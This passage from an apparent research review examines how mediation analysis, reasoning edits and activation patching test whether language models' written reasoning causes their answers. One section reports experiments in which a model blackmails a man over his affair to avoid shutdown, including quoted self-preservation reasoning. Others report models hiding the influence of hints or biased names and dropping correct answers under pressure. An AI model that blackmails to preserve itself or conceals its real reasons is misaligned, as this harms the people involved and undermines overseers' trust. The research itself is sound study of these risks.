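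The evidence that conversation in general helps is weaker. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational features improved accuracy by only 4.2 points more than strengthening random features of other kinds.

In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned small models on solved problems before reinforcement learning. One version of each model learned from dialogues between characters and another from monologues. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the dialogue version of Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 38% accuracy and the monologue version 28%, although the two later converged. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures after 150 steps were 40% and 18%.

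This is good evidence that the dialogues helped these small models learn, but they may have helped by teaching error correction rather than through conversation itself. In one published pair of examples, a character in the dialogue wrongly rules out a solution and another corrects the mistake, while the monologue goes straight to the answer. Kim and colleagues also collected no human reasoning on these problems, so the comparison with human discussion rests on the style of the text and on earlier research about teams.

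### Human and simulated reasons for buying sunscreen

Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, collected reasons from people. Ninety-four Indian women rated how likely they were to buy each of three sunscreen concepts, from 1 to 5, and explained why. The concepts were an Ayurvedic sunscreen, one formulated by a dermatologist, and an expensive Korean one. Language models, which were not given the ratings, coded the explanations on seven themes, such as price, safety and trust in the evidence. A theme scored +1 if it favored buying, −1 if it counted against it, and 0 if it was absent.

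Pandey and Jajoo then predicted the ratings given by women they had left out when fitting the regression. A regression that used only the women's characteristics, their sunscreen habits and the product had an average error of 0.863 points. Adding the coded reasons reduced it to 0.625. When the regression already included ratings of how believable and how different the product seemed, adding the reasons reduced the error from 0.717 to 0.564.

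But the women explained their ratings after giving them. Someone who has just said she would probably not buy a product will naturally list objections, whatever led her to that rating. A decide-first system like System B could produce the same improvement in prediction, so Pandey and Jajoo do not claim to have estimated an indirect effect.

They next asked a language model to predict each woman's reasons from her characteristics, her habits and the product description, and put these simulated reasons into the same regression. They tested this on 30 difficult cases:

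| Reasons given to the regression | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| The woman's own reasons | 1.278 |
| No reasons (all themes set to 0) | 1.760 |
| Human reasons shuffled between cases | 1.853 |
| Reasons simulated by the language model | 2.276 |

Using the simulated reasons was worse than using none. The language model included 63% of the themes the women had raised, but they had raised only 21% of the themes it listed. It often repeated the product's selling points. For example, one woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin, while a simulated reason might count the natural ingredients in the product's favor.

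The comparison puts the language model at a disadvantage because the human reasons came from the same woman whose rating the regression was predicting, and she wrote them with that rating in mind. Even a model that reasoned exactly as people do could not know which of several sensible objections she would raise. But a model that guessed cautiously should do no worse than a row of zeros. The simulated reasons did worse, so they were misleading as well as uncertain.

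### How an edit estimates the effect of a step

Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this by adding biasing features to prompts, which models might not mention in their reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, truncated or corrupted the reasoning. Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, treated faithfulness as a question of causal mediation.

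Suppose a model writes steps s₁ to sₙ and then gives the answer B. To test step k, researchers keep the question and the earlier steps, replace sₖ with a different step s'ₖ, and have the model finish many times. They do the same with the original step, because answers also vary by chance. The effect of the edit is

P(B | question, s₁ … sₖ₋₁, s'ₖ) − P(B | question, s₁ … sₖ₋₁, sₖ)

If the model answers B in 90 of 100 runs with the original step and in 30 of 100 with the new one, the edit lowers the probability of B by 60 percentage points.

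What this number means depends on the later steps:

| Edit | Later steps | What the change in the answer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Truncate before step k | none; the model must answer at once | how much the answer depends on the rest of the reasoning |
| Corrupt or replace step k | none; the model must answer at once | the effect of the step without any chance of repair |
| Corrupt or replace step k | the model writes them anew | the total effect, including any repair |
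| Corrupt or replace step k | the original ones stay | the effect that does not pass through the later steps |

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts a reasoning step and deletes everything after it. *Project Ariadne* (2026), which proposes a way to audit AI agents, has the agent write the later steps again. If researchers keep the original later steps, those steps may repeat the result that the edit removed, which could keep the answer from changing.

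Editing the written reasoning prevents the network's hidden state from being a common cause of the reasoning and the answer, as it can be in Kim and colleagues' SEM. When researchers run the network on the edited text, it computes its internal values afresh from the question and that text. Because the researchers choose the edit, the quality of the model's own attempt cannot determine which reasoning step it receives. This identifies the effect of the text on the answer, which may differ from the effect of the internal process that originally produced the text.

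Many of these tests use only problems that the model answered correctly, so that a wrong answer after the edit is easier to interpret. This also selects easier problems, which a model is more likely to solve without its written reasoning.

### Edits that models follow and edits that they repair

In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave a model a list of invented facts of the form "The r of X is Y". The model had to follow a chain of two to six facts to the answer, writing down each result. They replaced one written result with another name from the list, so that following the chain from there led to a specific wrong answer. In 873 such edits, Qwen3-4B gave that wrong answer 88.2% of the time.

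This is strong evidence that the written steps matter in this task, because an edit that only confused the model would rarely lead to the predicted name. It may still overstate how much the model relied on the steps before the edit, since a model that had already computed the answer internally might follow the altered text anyway. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane left the text alone and changed the network's activations at that step, the predicted answer appeared in 76.9% of cases. But even changing the activations for the underlying fact in the prompt worked in only 83%, so part of the gap may arise because changing activations is a weaker intervention than editing the text.

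von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, found that models usually recover from an edit. They made seven kinds of change at five points in the reasoning of nine open-weight models, and sampled eight continuations each time, for a total of 2.9 million. The changes included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, and the beginning of reasoning about an unrelated topic. In most conditions, nearly all problems still had a correct answer in at least five of the eight continuations. Early edits did more damage than late ones, and larger models recovered better.

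The two results are compatible. In the lookup task, the false name is plausible, and nothing later contradicts it. In the mathematics task, a Wikipedia paragraph in the middle of an algebra problem is easy to ignore, and a false step often leads to a contradiction. The share of answers that change therefore depends on the task and the edit, and is not a fixed property of the model.

Recovery is also poor evidence that the reasoning was unnecessary, because the models often needed more reasoning to recover. Irrelevant or misleading insertions could more than triple the length of the reasoning. Expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check", were central to finding the error.

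Having another model paraphrase the reasoning did reduce accuracy, even though the content stayed the same. The paraphrase removed many expressions of doubt, and the original model then checked itself less. Researchers who rewrite a step to change its content may therefore also change its style, which can have its own effect.

### Sentences that the model would write itself

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) address unnatural edits by letting the model write the replacement. They keep the reasoning up to a certain point, sample many next sentences, and select one with the desired meaning, such as an expression of doubt. Given the same earlier text, chance determines what the model writes next, so this resembles a randomized experiment.

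A test of the method used a scenario in which a model can threaten to reveal a man's affair, apparently to avoid being shut down or replaced. Sentences against blackmail had little effect on the final decision if they were handwritten, came from other models, or were written by the same model in a different context. Sentences that the model wrote at that point in its reasoning had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. An experiment that used only handwritten edits might have led researchers to wrongly conclude that the reasoning hardly influenced the decision.

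Another problem is that a deleted idea may return a few sentences later. To measure a sentence's importance, Macar and colleagues compared the outcomes when its content was present with those when it was absent from the whole of the remaining reasoning. They sorted outcomes into categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance, and calculated

importance = Σ p'(outcome) × ln[p'(outcome) / p(outcome)]

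where p is the distribution with the sentence and p' the distribution without it. The result is zero if the two are identical.

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", scored about 0.001 to 0.003 and were the easiest to remove. For a yes-or-no outcome with a probability near 50%, these scores correspond to a change of 2 to 4 percentage points. Macar and colleagues conclude that these sentences are closer to rationalizations than to causes. The stated motive would still look like a mediator to anyone who only coded the text.

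Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence, but this is harder to interpret because the comparison uses only runs in which the plan never came back, and a run without any plan to blackmail will rarely end in blackmail. The plan could be the decision itself or the first visible sign of an earlier one.

### Reasoning written under a hint

Macar and colleagues also came close to measuring a natural indirect effect. Let X be a hint in the prompt, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", let M be the reasoning and let Y be the answer. Then Y(x, M(x')) is the model's answer when the prompt has no hint (x) but the reasoning is what the model would have written with the hint (x'). Researchers can obtain this answer by copying the reasoning from a prompt with the hint into one without it.

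Suppose the hint raises the share of B answers from 20% to 50%. Researchers then copy randomly chosen reasoning from the hinted runs into the unhinted prompt, and the model answers B 45% of the time. The indirect effect through the reasoning is 25 points, and the remaining 5 points are the hint's direct effect.

Macar and colleagues used 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint toward a wrong answer had changed the behavior of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. For each question, they chose one piece of reasoning that never mentioned the hint. They copied its first sentence into the unhinted prompt, then its first two sentences, and so on, sampling 100 answers each time. The hinted answer usually became gradually more common as they added sentences. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in the hinted runs. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint influences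 many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider.

The increase does not measure the indirect effect, because the experiment used only reasoning that had ended in the hinted answer. Such reasoning will usually lead to that answer again, with or without a hint. Copying randomly chosen hinted reasoning, as in the invented example, would avoid this problem. Researchers could also compare the selected reasoning with unhinted reasoning that ended in the same answer.

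### Answers settled before the reasoning

A model might settle on an answer internally before it writes any reasoning. Researchers look for this with a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts the answer from the network's internal values. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Changing the internal values along the direction the probe found reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning then often justified the new decision.

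*Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that on easier questions, a probe and truncation (stopping the model early and forcing it to answer) both revealed the model's final answer near the start of its reasoning, well before a reader could tell it from the text. On harder questions, the answer became predictable only as the reasoning progressed, which suggests that the model needed the reasoning to find it.

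A probe can sometimes predict a model's answer before the model has decided on it. If nine out of ten questions about the weather lead a model to call a tool, a probe can predict the call just by detecting that the question is about the weather. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) draws this distinction and describes other studies with different results, including one in which precise answers became readable only one or two steps before the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues' intervention is stronger evidence than prediction alone, but with a rate of 7%, the later reasoning could still matter a lot.

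The final answer can also differ from the one the reasoning supports. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) pressured Qwen3-32B to abandon correct answers. When the model first gave in, its written reasoning was still correct in 50% to 55% of cases, depending on the set of questions. Something other than the reasoning's conclusion must have influenced the answers in those cases. The gap between reasoning and answer was much smaller in a model that writes both as one continuous text.

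### Influence, disclosure and resemblance

A model's written reasoning can influence its answer without including everything that caused that answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models and generated 45,000 responses to 50 queries, with and without the hints. The hints changed the responses, but the models did not report that influence.

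Macar and colleagues give a more practical example, in which Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants whose résumés differed only in names that suggested a particular gender and ethnicity. Sentences in the model's reasoning that called the applicant overqualified made a rejection more likely. The name changed which considerations the model wrote about, and those changes help explain the bias in its decisions. Yet models in such tests almost never mention gender or ethnicity as a reason.

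To test for an undisclosed cause, researchers can change the cause while keeping the reasoning fixed. If a model with identical reasoning still helps less often when the prompt mentions four other bystanders, the number of bystanders has a direct effect, meaning one that does not pass through the reasoning. Finding no direct effect does not prove that the reasoning discloses the cause, because the number of bystanders might act entirely through the reasoning without being given as a reason. For example, it might make the model write more about the risks of helping.

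Written steps can influence a model's answer without resembling human reasoning. The steps in Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's lookup task had a large influence on the answer, but the prompt told the model which steps to write. A comparison with people would need human reasoning about the same problems, preferably from people who explain their thoughts while deciding. Even close agreement could come from the training text. If a model wrote that it noticed an emergency, recognized the danger and felt responsible, deleting the sentence about responsibility would show whether that sentence affects the model's decision, but not whether feeling responsible plays the same part in a person's decision.

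## Mediation analysis inside the model

Systems A and B give identical answers, but they react differently if someone changes the sense of responsibility itself. Researchers can attempt this intervention on a language model with published weights, where the mediator can be a hidden state instead of a rating or a sentence. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) points out that interventions this precise and reversible would be impossible or unethical in people.

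### Copying an activation between runs

An activation is the value that one component of the network computes for a given prompt. The components that matter most here are neurons, which process information at one position in the text, and attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. Activation patching measures how much of an effect passes through a component:

1. Run the network on a source prompt, x', and save the component's activation.
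2. Run it on a base prompt, x, and record the probabilities of the possible answers.
3. Run it on the base prompt again, but overwrite the component's activation with the saved one and let the network compute everything after it as usual.

The change in the answer between the second and third runs is

Y(x, M(x')) − Y(x, M(x))

which is the natural indirect effect for that pair of prompts.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, introduced this use of mediation analysis to study gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. To find a neuron's indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but gave the neuron the value it has for "man". To find the direct effect, they changed the prompt to "man" but kept the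 neuron at its value for "nurse". The same method works for attention heads. In a related test on the smallest standard GPT-2, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them.

Patching removes several assumptions that human mediation studies need. The third run produces Y(x, M(x')) directly, so researchers do not have to estimate it from other respondents. They also set the value of M themselves, so it does not matter whether a persona, a phrase in the prompt or another part of the hidden state normally influences both M and Y. Even a variable like distress, which the situation affects and which affects both M and Y, is not a problem. It influences M as it would under the source prompt and everything else as it would under the base prompt, as the definition requires. Researchers measure the effect separately for each pair of prompts, so they do not need to assume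 linearity either.

Researchers still have to establish what the component represents. If patching a neuron makes a model more willing to help, the neuron might represent responsibility, danger or simply the word "yes".

### Three stages in a rule task

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, designed their patches to separate such possibilities. They gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern and the start of a third. The last word repeats the first word in the ABA pattern and the second word in the ABB pattern. The words were random, so the model could not rely on familiar associations. It answered correctly 95% of the time.

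The study used two kinds of patch, shown here with invented words:

| Patch | Base prompt | Source prompt | Predicted answer after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | lamp fork lamp, sky tree sky, shoe rain … (shoe) | fork lamp lamp, tree sky sky, rain shoe … (shoe) | rain |
| Word | lamp fork lamp, sky tree sky, shoe rain … (shoe) | lamp fork lamp, sky tree sky, rain shoe … (rain) | rain |

In the rule patch, "shoe" is the correct answer to both prompts. If the patched activation carries the rule "repeat the second word", the model should answer "rain", whereas copying the source prompt's answer would produce "shoe".

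Yang and colleagues scored each patch by how far it moved the model toward the predicted answer:

s = [f\*(new) − f\*(old)] − [f(new) − f(old)]

Here f is the model's score for an answer before it becomes a probability, and the star marks the patched run. Suppose "shoe" scores 12 and "rain" scores 9 without the patch, and 10 and 11 with it. Then s = (11 − 10) − (9 − 12) = 4.

High scores were concentrated in three groups of attention heads:

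| Group | Layers | Position in the prompt | Effective patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | early | last word of each complete example | rule |
| Symbolic induction heads | intermediate | end of the prompt | rule |
| Retrieval heads | later | end of the prompt | word |

According to Yang and colleagues, the first group works out which role each word plays, the second predicts the role that comes next, and the third finds the word with that role. The evidence for this order is much better than an SEM could provide, because information flows only from earlier layers to later ones while the network computes one token. The retrieval heads therefore cannot have caused the activity of the symbol abstraction heads during that computation.

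The heads also drew information from the expected places. For instance, at the third word of an example, the symbol abstraction heads attended mostly to the first word under ABA and to the second under ABB. Switching off the highest-scoring heads in any of the groups quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. When the researchers instead switched off low-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all the heads to get the same effect.

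These tests measure each group separately, so they give stronger evidence that all three groups matter than that each group passes its result to the next. A direct test would patch the first group while holding the second at its original values. If the answer then stayed the same, the first group's effect would have to pass through the second.

Yang and colleagues also caution that the match with their proposed stages is only approximate, because the supposedly abstract activations still carry some information about the particular words. They see a possible parallel with people, whose logical reasoning also depends on subject matter. But the human evidence is still behavioral. Psychologists have used a similar task with seven-month-old infants to argue that people process symbols, but they did not intervene on the infants' neural activity the way patching intervenes on a model's activations.

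### Testing a proposed chain of steps

Causal abstraction makes this kind of test more general. Researchers propose an algorithm, decide which part of the network might hold each of its variables, and check whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes this as hypothesizing a causal model of the network and verifying that the network behaves as the model predicts under interventions.

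The basic test is an interchange intervention. Suppose the proposed algorithm for adding two-digit numbers has a variable that records whether to carry a one. The base problem is 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and the source problem is 18 + 11, which doesn't. Giving the algorithm the source's carry value changes its answer to the base problem from 91 to 81. Researchers then copy the corresponding part of the network's hidden state from the source run into the base run. If the network also answers 81, the intervention counts as a match. The share of matches over many pairs is the interchange intervention accuracy.

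A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often use an alignment map φ, a reversible function that converts the hidden state into new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates and convert back:

new state = φ⁻¹(φ(base state), with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(source state))

Distributed alignment search, a method from Atticus Geiger and colleagues, adjusts φ until the network and the algorithm agree as often as possible. In the original version of the method, φ can only rotate the space of hidden states.

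For the bystander theory, such a test could distinguish A from B, because only A's decision depends on the judgment of responsibility. A full test of the five-step chain would need successful swaps for every step.

### Psychological theories tested in this way

Few researchers have tested a psychological theory inside a language model, and two of the clearest examples concern judgments about emotion, not decisions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2025) tested appraisal theory, which holds that emotions result from how people evaluate a situation. For example, people tend to feel guilty about an unpleasant event if they think they caused it, and sad otherwise.

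The models identified the writer's emotion from descriptions of real events. Copying activations from one description's run into another's often changed the answer to the first description's emotion. For attention and feed-forward units, this worked mainly in the middle layers. Copying the whole hidden state near the end of the network also worked, which is unsurprising because the state nearly contains the answer by then.

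Tak and colleagues then strengthened the internal direction for an appraisal in Llama 3.2 1B, and the emotions the model named changed as the theory predicts. For instance, strengthening the direction for the person's own responsibility moved answers from sadness toward guilt. This shows that the appraisal direction can influence the answer. It doesn't establish that the model normally evaluates responsibility before it names an emotion, because the directions for self-blame and guilt may overlap, so that strengthening one also strengthens the other.

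Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, tested a theory of jealousy on eight models. In this theory, another person's superior performance triggers jealousy, and the activity's importance to one's identity amplifies it. They found an internal direction for each factor, removed the overlap between the two directions, and added or subtracted each one while the model rated jealousy in short stories. Both directions changed the ratings as expected. A placebo direction, for whether the story took place on a Tuesday or a Thursday, had little effect.

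The placebo is a valuable control, but the study does not test how the two factors combine. Shou and Guan fitted an additive regression to the models' internal jealousy scores and found a good fit. Their theory, however, implies an interaction, since importance should matter only when the other person does better. Their own rule for labeling the stories shows the difference:

| Other person does better | Activity is important | Jealousy label |
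|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 5 |
| yes | no | 2 |
| no | yes | 1 |
| no | no | 1 |

If the four kinds of story are equally common, an additive formula explains 79% of the variance in these labels, even though the rule is not additive. A good additive fit is therefore weak evidence about how the factors combine. A sharper test would strengthen importance only in stories where the other person also fails, because the theory predicts little change there.

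It also matters whether an intervention produces the predicted change or just any change. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) alters an agent's activations and counts predicted changes separately from changes of any kind. An edit that merely disrupts the network may change the decision without revealing anything about the step the researchers were testing.

### Many explanations for one small network

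Even with access to every internal value, more than one explanation may fit a model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a tiny network on XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in several ways. One algorithm checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then combines the results. Another checks separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is. These algorithms have different intermediate steps but always give the same answer.

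The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so Méloux and colleagues could search exhaustively for circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its behavior on their own. They found 85 perfect circuits. On average, each had about 536 valid interpretations as a series of logical operations, for a total of 45,543. They also tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions and found that both could be mapped onto the network with perfect accuracy, in a total of 159 ways.

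When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to four functions.

Some of these explanations could be true at the same time, since a network may compute the same intermediate result in two places. Méloux and colleagues still count explanations as incompatible if they locate the same algorithm in different parts of the network. The more serious problem for a theory of decision steps is that different algorithms can pass the same test.

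A task with only four possible inputs also offers few chances to detect a wrong explanation. Language models face far more varied inputs, but Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a related problem in three small pretrained models. The questions required two steps, such as identifying the main character of *The Lion King* (Simba) and then that character's enemy (Scar). For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step only. This usually changed the model's answer to that of the first step, for example from Scar to Simba.

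Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This result is more limited than the one for XOR because it concerns which neurons can change the answer, not which algorithm the model uses.

The choice of examples and methods can also matter. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces several common failures, including false discoveries and poor generalization, to the lack of a unique explanation. It also warns that identifiability is still only an analogy in interpretability, because researchers have not yet stated their questions as a formal statistical problem.

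### When the map does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If the alignment map can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly onto any network that performs the task.

The main reason is that a hidden state usually preserves enough information to identify the whole prompt. A sufficiently flexible map can use that information to compute the algorithm's variable, then turn each swap into a hidden state that makes the network give the required answer. The map then carries out the algorithm, and the network need not use it.

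The experiments went further than the theorem. In one task, language models had to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm identifies the order in which the names appear, then selects one. With a flexible map, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random weights.

The most obvious remedy is to restrict the map to linear functions, which cannot do such elaborate computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model encoding a causal variable nonlinearly, but small networks sometimes do, and a linear map could miss those variables. Sutter and colleagues therefore recommend deciding case by case how much complexity to allow, and offer no general rule.

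*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can also mislead. Suppose one internal direction, d, records whether a sentence's subject is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1), and another, s, determines whether the next verb is singular (negative) or plural (positive). The network never uses d to choose the verb. All the subjects are singular, so s is −1.

We now define new coordinates u = d and v = s − d, so that s = u + v. "The man" has u = −1 and v = 0, while "the woman" has u = 1 and v = −2. Copying u from the woman's sentence to the man's gives s = 1 + 0 = 1, and the verb becomes plural. Copying it the other way gives s = −1 − 2 = −3, and the verb stays singular. The new coordinates create this link between u and s, so the intervention wrongly suggests that the network uses gender to choose the verb's number.

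The researchers found such "parasite features" in real language models. In Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly extended rotation appeared to locate the carry variable used in addition. Removing the two dimensions it found lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model apparently did not need them to add. A researcher who looked only at interchange intervention accuracy would have reported a success. Plotting the model's answers across those two dimensions also showed the problem, because the direction that separated the prompts was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer.

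### Stricter tests and several valid descriptions

Researchers can also require an explanation to generalize. In Sutter and colleagues' name task, the flexible maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on names absent from their training data. A map that had captured the network's real mechanism should have worked on those names too. To apply this test to a decision theory, researchers could train the map on medical emergencies and test it on fires or cyberbullying.

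However, generalization alone is not enough. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, and the effect carried over to new questions. Yet replacing the same neurons' values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons helped the model answer, but their values were nearly constant across questions, so they apparently did not encode which city was the capital.

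Méloux and colleagues discuss a more permissive reply, accepting several explanations if each helps people predict or control the network. Physicists similarly accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the same motion in different terms. Accepting several explanations seems reasonable for an engineer who only wants to change a model's behavior.

Accepting more than one explanation is less satisfactory when the claim is that a model reasons as people do. If one accepted explanation includes a judgment of responsibility and another does not, the evidence does not show whether the model takes that step. Alternative circuits can also differ in more than description. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

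Researchers can still draw conclusions from what all the successful explanations share. If every algorithm that passes has a responsibility variable that affects the decision, the variable's exact location matters much less. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes a related distinction between a high-level model that agrees with the network under interventions and one whose variables also have known locations inside it.

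### Backup components and unnatural activations

Components that can replace each other make indirect effects hard to interpret. Suppose a model helps if either of two attention heads signals responsibility, and both normally do. Copying a "not responsible" activation into either head alone changes nothing, so each head appears to have no effect. Copying it into both stops the model from helping. When neither head signals responsibility, copying a "responsible" activation into either one makes the model help.

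Real models have such backups. Yavuz describes earlier work in which some heads took over when researchers disabled others, and later layers compensated for the loss of earlier ones (the Hydra effect). This is why *Parasite Features* treats the small drop in addition accuracy as strong but not conclusive evidence that the model did not use the removed dimensions. Testing components in groups helps, but the number of possible groups doubles with every component added.

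An intervention can also put the network into a state that no ordinary prompt produces. For example, the capital city neurons typically had magnitudes around 2.5 and varied by only about 0.12 between questions, so setting them to zero moved them far outside their normal range. This showed what happens when a nearly constant signal disappears.

Copying an activation from a real run is safer, but the combination may still be unnatural. For example, part of the network may respond to "man" while the rest responds to "nurse". Makelov and colleagues warned in 2023 that patching a network can activate dormant pathways that play no part in its normal computation. Wu and colleagues replied that using a direction the network normally ignores does not necessarily make an explanation wrong. Checking that the patched state resembles ordinary ones is useful but not sufficient, because a parasite feature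 may move the network into a state it enters naturally for other prompts.

### Systems reachable only through an interface

A researcher with only black-box access cannot run any of these tests. They can change the prompt and, where the interface allows it, the written reasoning. These changes can identify the effect of the text on the answer, but not an indirect effect through a hidden state.

Such experiments can still reveal more than prediction accuracy does. *CAREBench* (2026) changed the appraisals that models used to predict people's emotions and compared the resulting changes in their predictions with changes in human ratings. For negative emotions, Claude, GPT and Qwen models followed the human changes moderately to strongly. Llama also predicted negative emotions reasonably well, but it responded much less consistently when the appraisals changed. A model can therefore predict emotions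 reasonably well without being very sensitive to the appraisals that are supposed to explain them.

Researchers can also study an open model and treat the result as a hypothesis about a closed one. The hypothesis may not hold, because different training can produce different mechanisms. In Yavuz's study, alternative groups of neurons were much more common in some models than in others.

A closed model's developer can run the internal tests itself or give outside researchers access. Esakkiraja and colleagues cite one such study, in which Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that Claude planned rhyming words before it finished a line of poetry. Without that access, a claim about a closed model's internal decision steps depends on the developer's evidence or on assumptions that outsiders cannot check.

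## Experimental designs that set each step

Researchers can control a closed model's input even though they can't see inside the model. For example, they can replace its responsibility rating with a different one and check whether its decision changes. Psychologists and statisticians developed designs like this for people, whose mental steps are much harder to set.

### The experimental causal chain

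Spencer, Zanna and Fong (2005), in *Establishing a Causal Chain*, argue that psychologists rely too much on measured mediators. They recommend separate experiments when researchers can both measure and set a step: one that sets X and measures M, and another that sets M and measures Y.

Their main example is a 1974 study by Word, Zanna and Cooper of how stereotypes can become self-fulfilling. White participants interviewed Black or White applicants and showed more distant body language toward the Black applicants. In another experiment, trained interviewers used either the more distant or the less distant body language with White applicants. Applicants who got the distant treatment did worse in the interview.

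Because the experimenters set the interviewers' behavior, no applicant trait could have influenced both that behavior and the result. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that the behavior set in one experiment must be the same variable as the behavior measured in the other. The design also doesn't easily show how much of X's effect passes through M.

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, point out that both links can be positive on average while the indirect effect is negative, so the links' average effects may not show its direction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in half the population a serious description raises responsibility by 3 points, and each point lowers willingness to help by 1. In the other half, the description lowers responsibility by 1 point, and each point raises willingness by 3. Each link has an average effect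 of +1, but the indirect effect is −3 for everyone.

When a step is easy to influence but hard to measure, Spencer and colleagues recommend manipulating something that should block or strengthen it. Zanna and Cooper (1974) had people write essays against their own opinions. People who felt free to refuse tended to change their opinions to fit the essay, supposedly because the contradiction made them tense. Everyone also took a placebo pill. The opinion change disappeared among people who expected the pill to make them tense, and was especially large among those who expected it to calm them.

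A bystander version would need no ratings. If additional bystanders reduce helping by reducing responsibility, officially putting one person in charge should remove the bystanders' effect. The sentence that assigns the role must not affect the decision in any other way, such as by making the event seem more serious.

### Parallel and crossover designs

In the parallel design, researchers randomly split the sample in two. They randomize only X in one half, and both X and M in the other. The indirect effect is then

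total effect of X (M left alone) − direct effect of X (M set, averaged over its values)

For example, systems A and B both have a total effect of 0.48. When responsibility is set to 1, A is equally likely to help in either kind of emergency, so its direct effect is zero and its indirect effect is 0.48. Under the same setting, a serious emergency still raises B's probability of helping by 0.48, so its direct effect is 0.48 and its indirect effect is zero.

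The formula assumes consistency and no interaction. Consistency means that a person responds to a given value of M in the same way whether it arose naturally or the researchers set it. No interaction means that the direct effect of X on each person does not depend on the value of M. This must hold for every individual, not just on average. Imai and colleagues construct a population in which it holds only on average, and the formula gives an indirect effect of 0 when the true value is 1.

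Without the no-interaction assumption, the parallel design gives only a range for the indirect effect. Imai and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated population based on an experiment with 266 people. In that experiment, a negative news story about a Latino immigrant raised both anxiety (M) and opposition to immigration (Y). These are the narrowest ranges that each design could guarantee, even with unlimited data:

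| Design | Indirect effect with the negative story (true value 0.301) | Indirect effect with the other stories (true value −0.045) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomize X only | −0.175 to 0.825 | −0.642 to 0.359 |
| Parallel | 0.090 to 0.693 | −0.362 to 0.358 |
| Parallel encouragement | 0.026 to 0.718 | −0.403 to 0.359 |

When M and Y are yes-or-no variables, randomizing only X can never establish the sign of the indirect effect, but the parallel design sometimes can, as in the middle column.

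The crossover design tests each person twice. Some people first read the serious description, and researchers record their level of responsibility. They then read the mild description while researchers hold responsibility at that level. Their second response is Y(x, M(x')), which researchers never observe in an ordinary experiment. The natural indirect effect is the average of these second responses minus the average first response of people who started with the mild description.

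This design doesn't need the no-interaction assumption, but it does need consistency, at least on average, and the first test must not influence the second. People may use the first description as a reference point for judging the second. Randomizing the order doesn't necessarily solve this problem, and *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) considers it too optimistic to assume that such carry-over effects cancel out.

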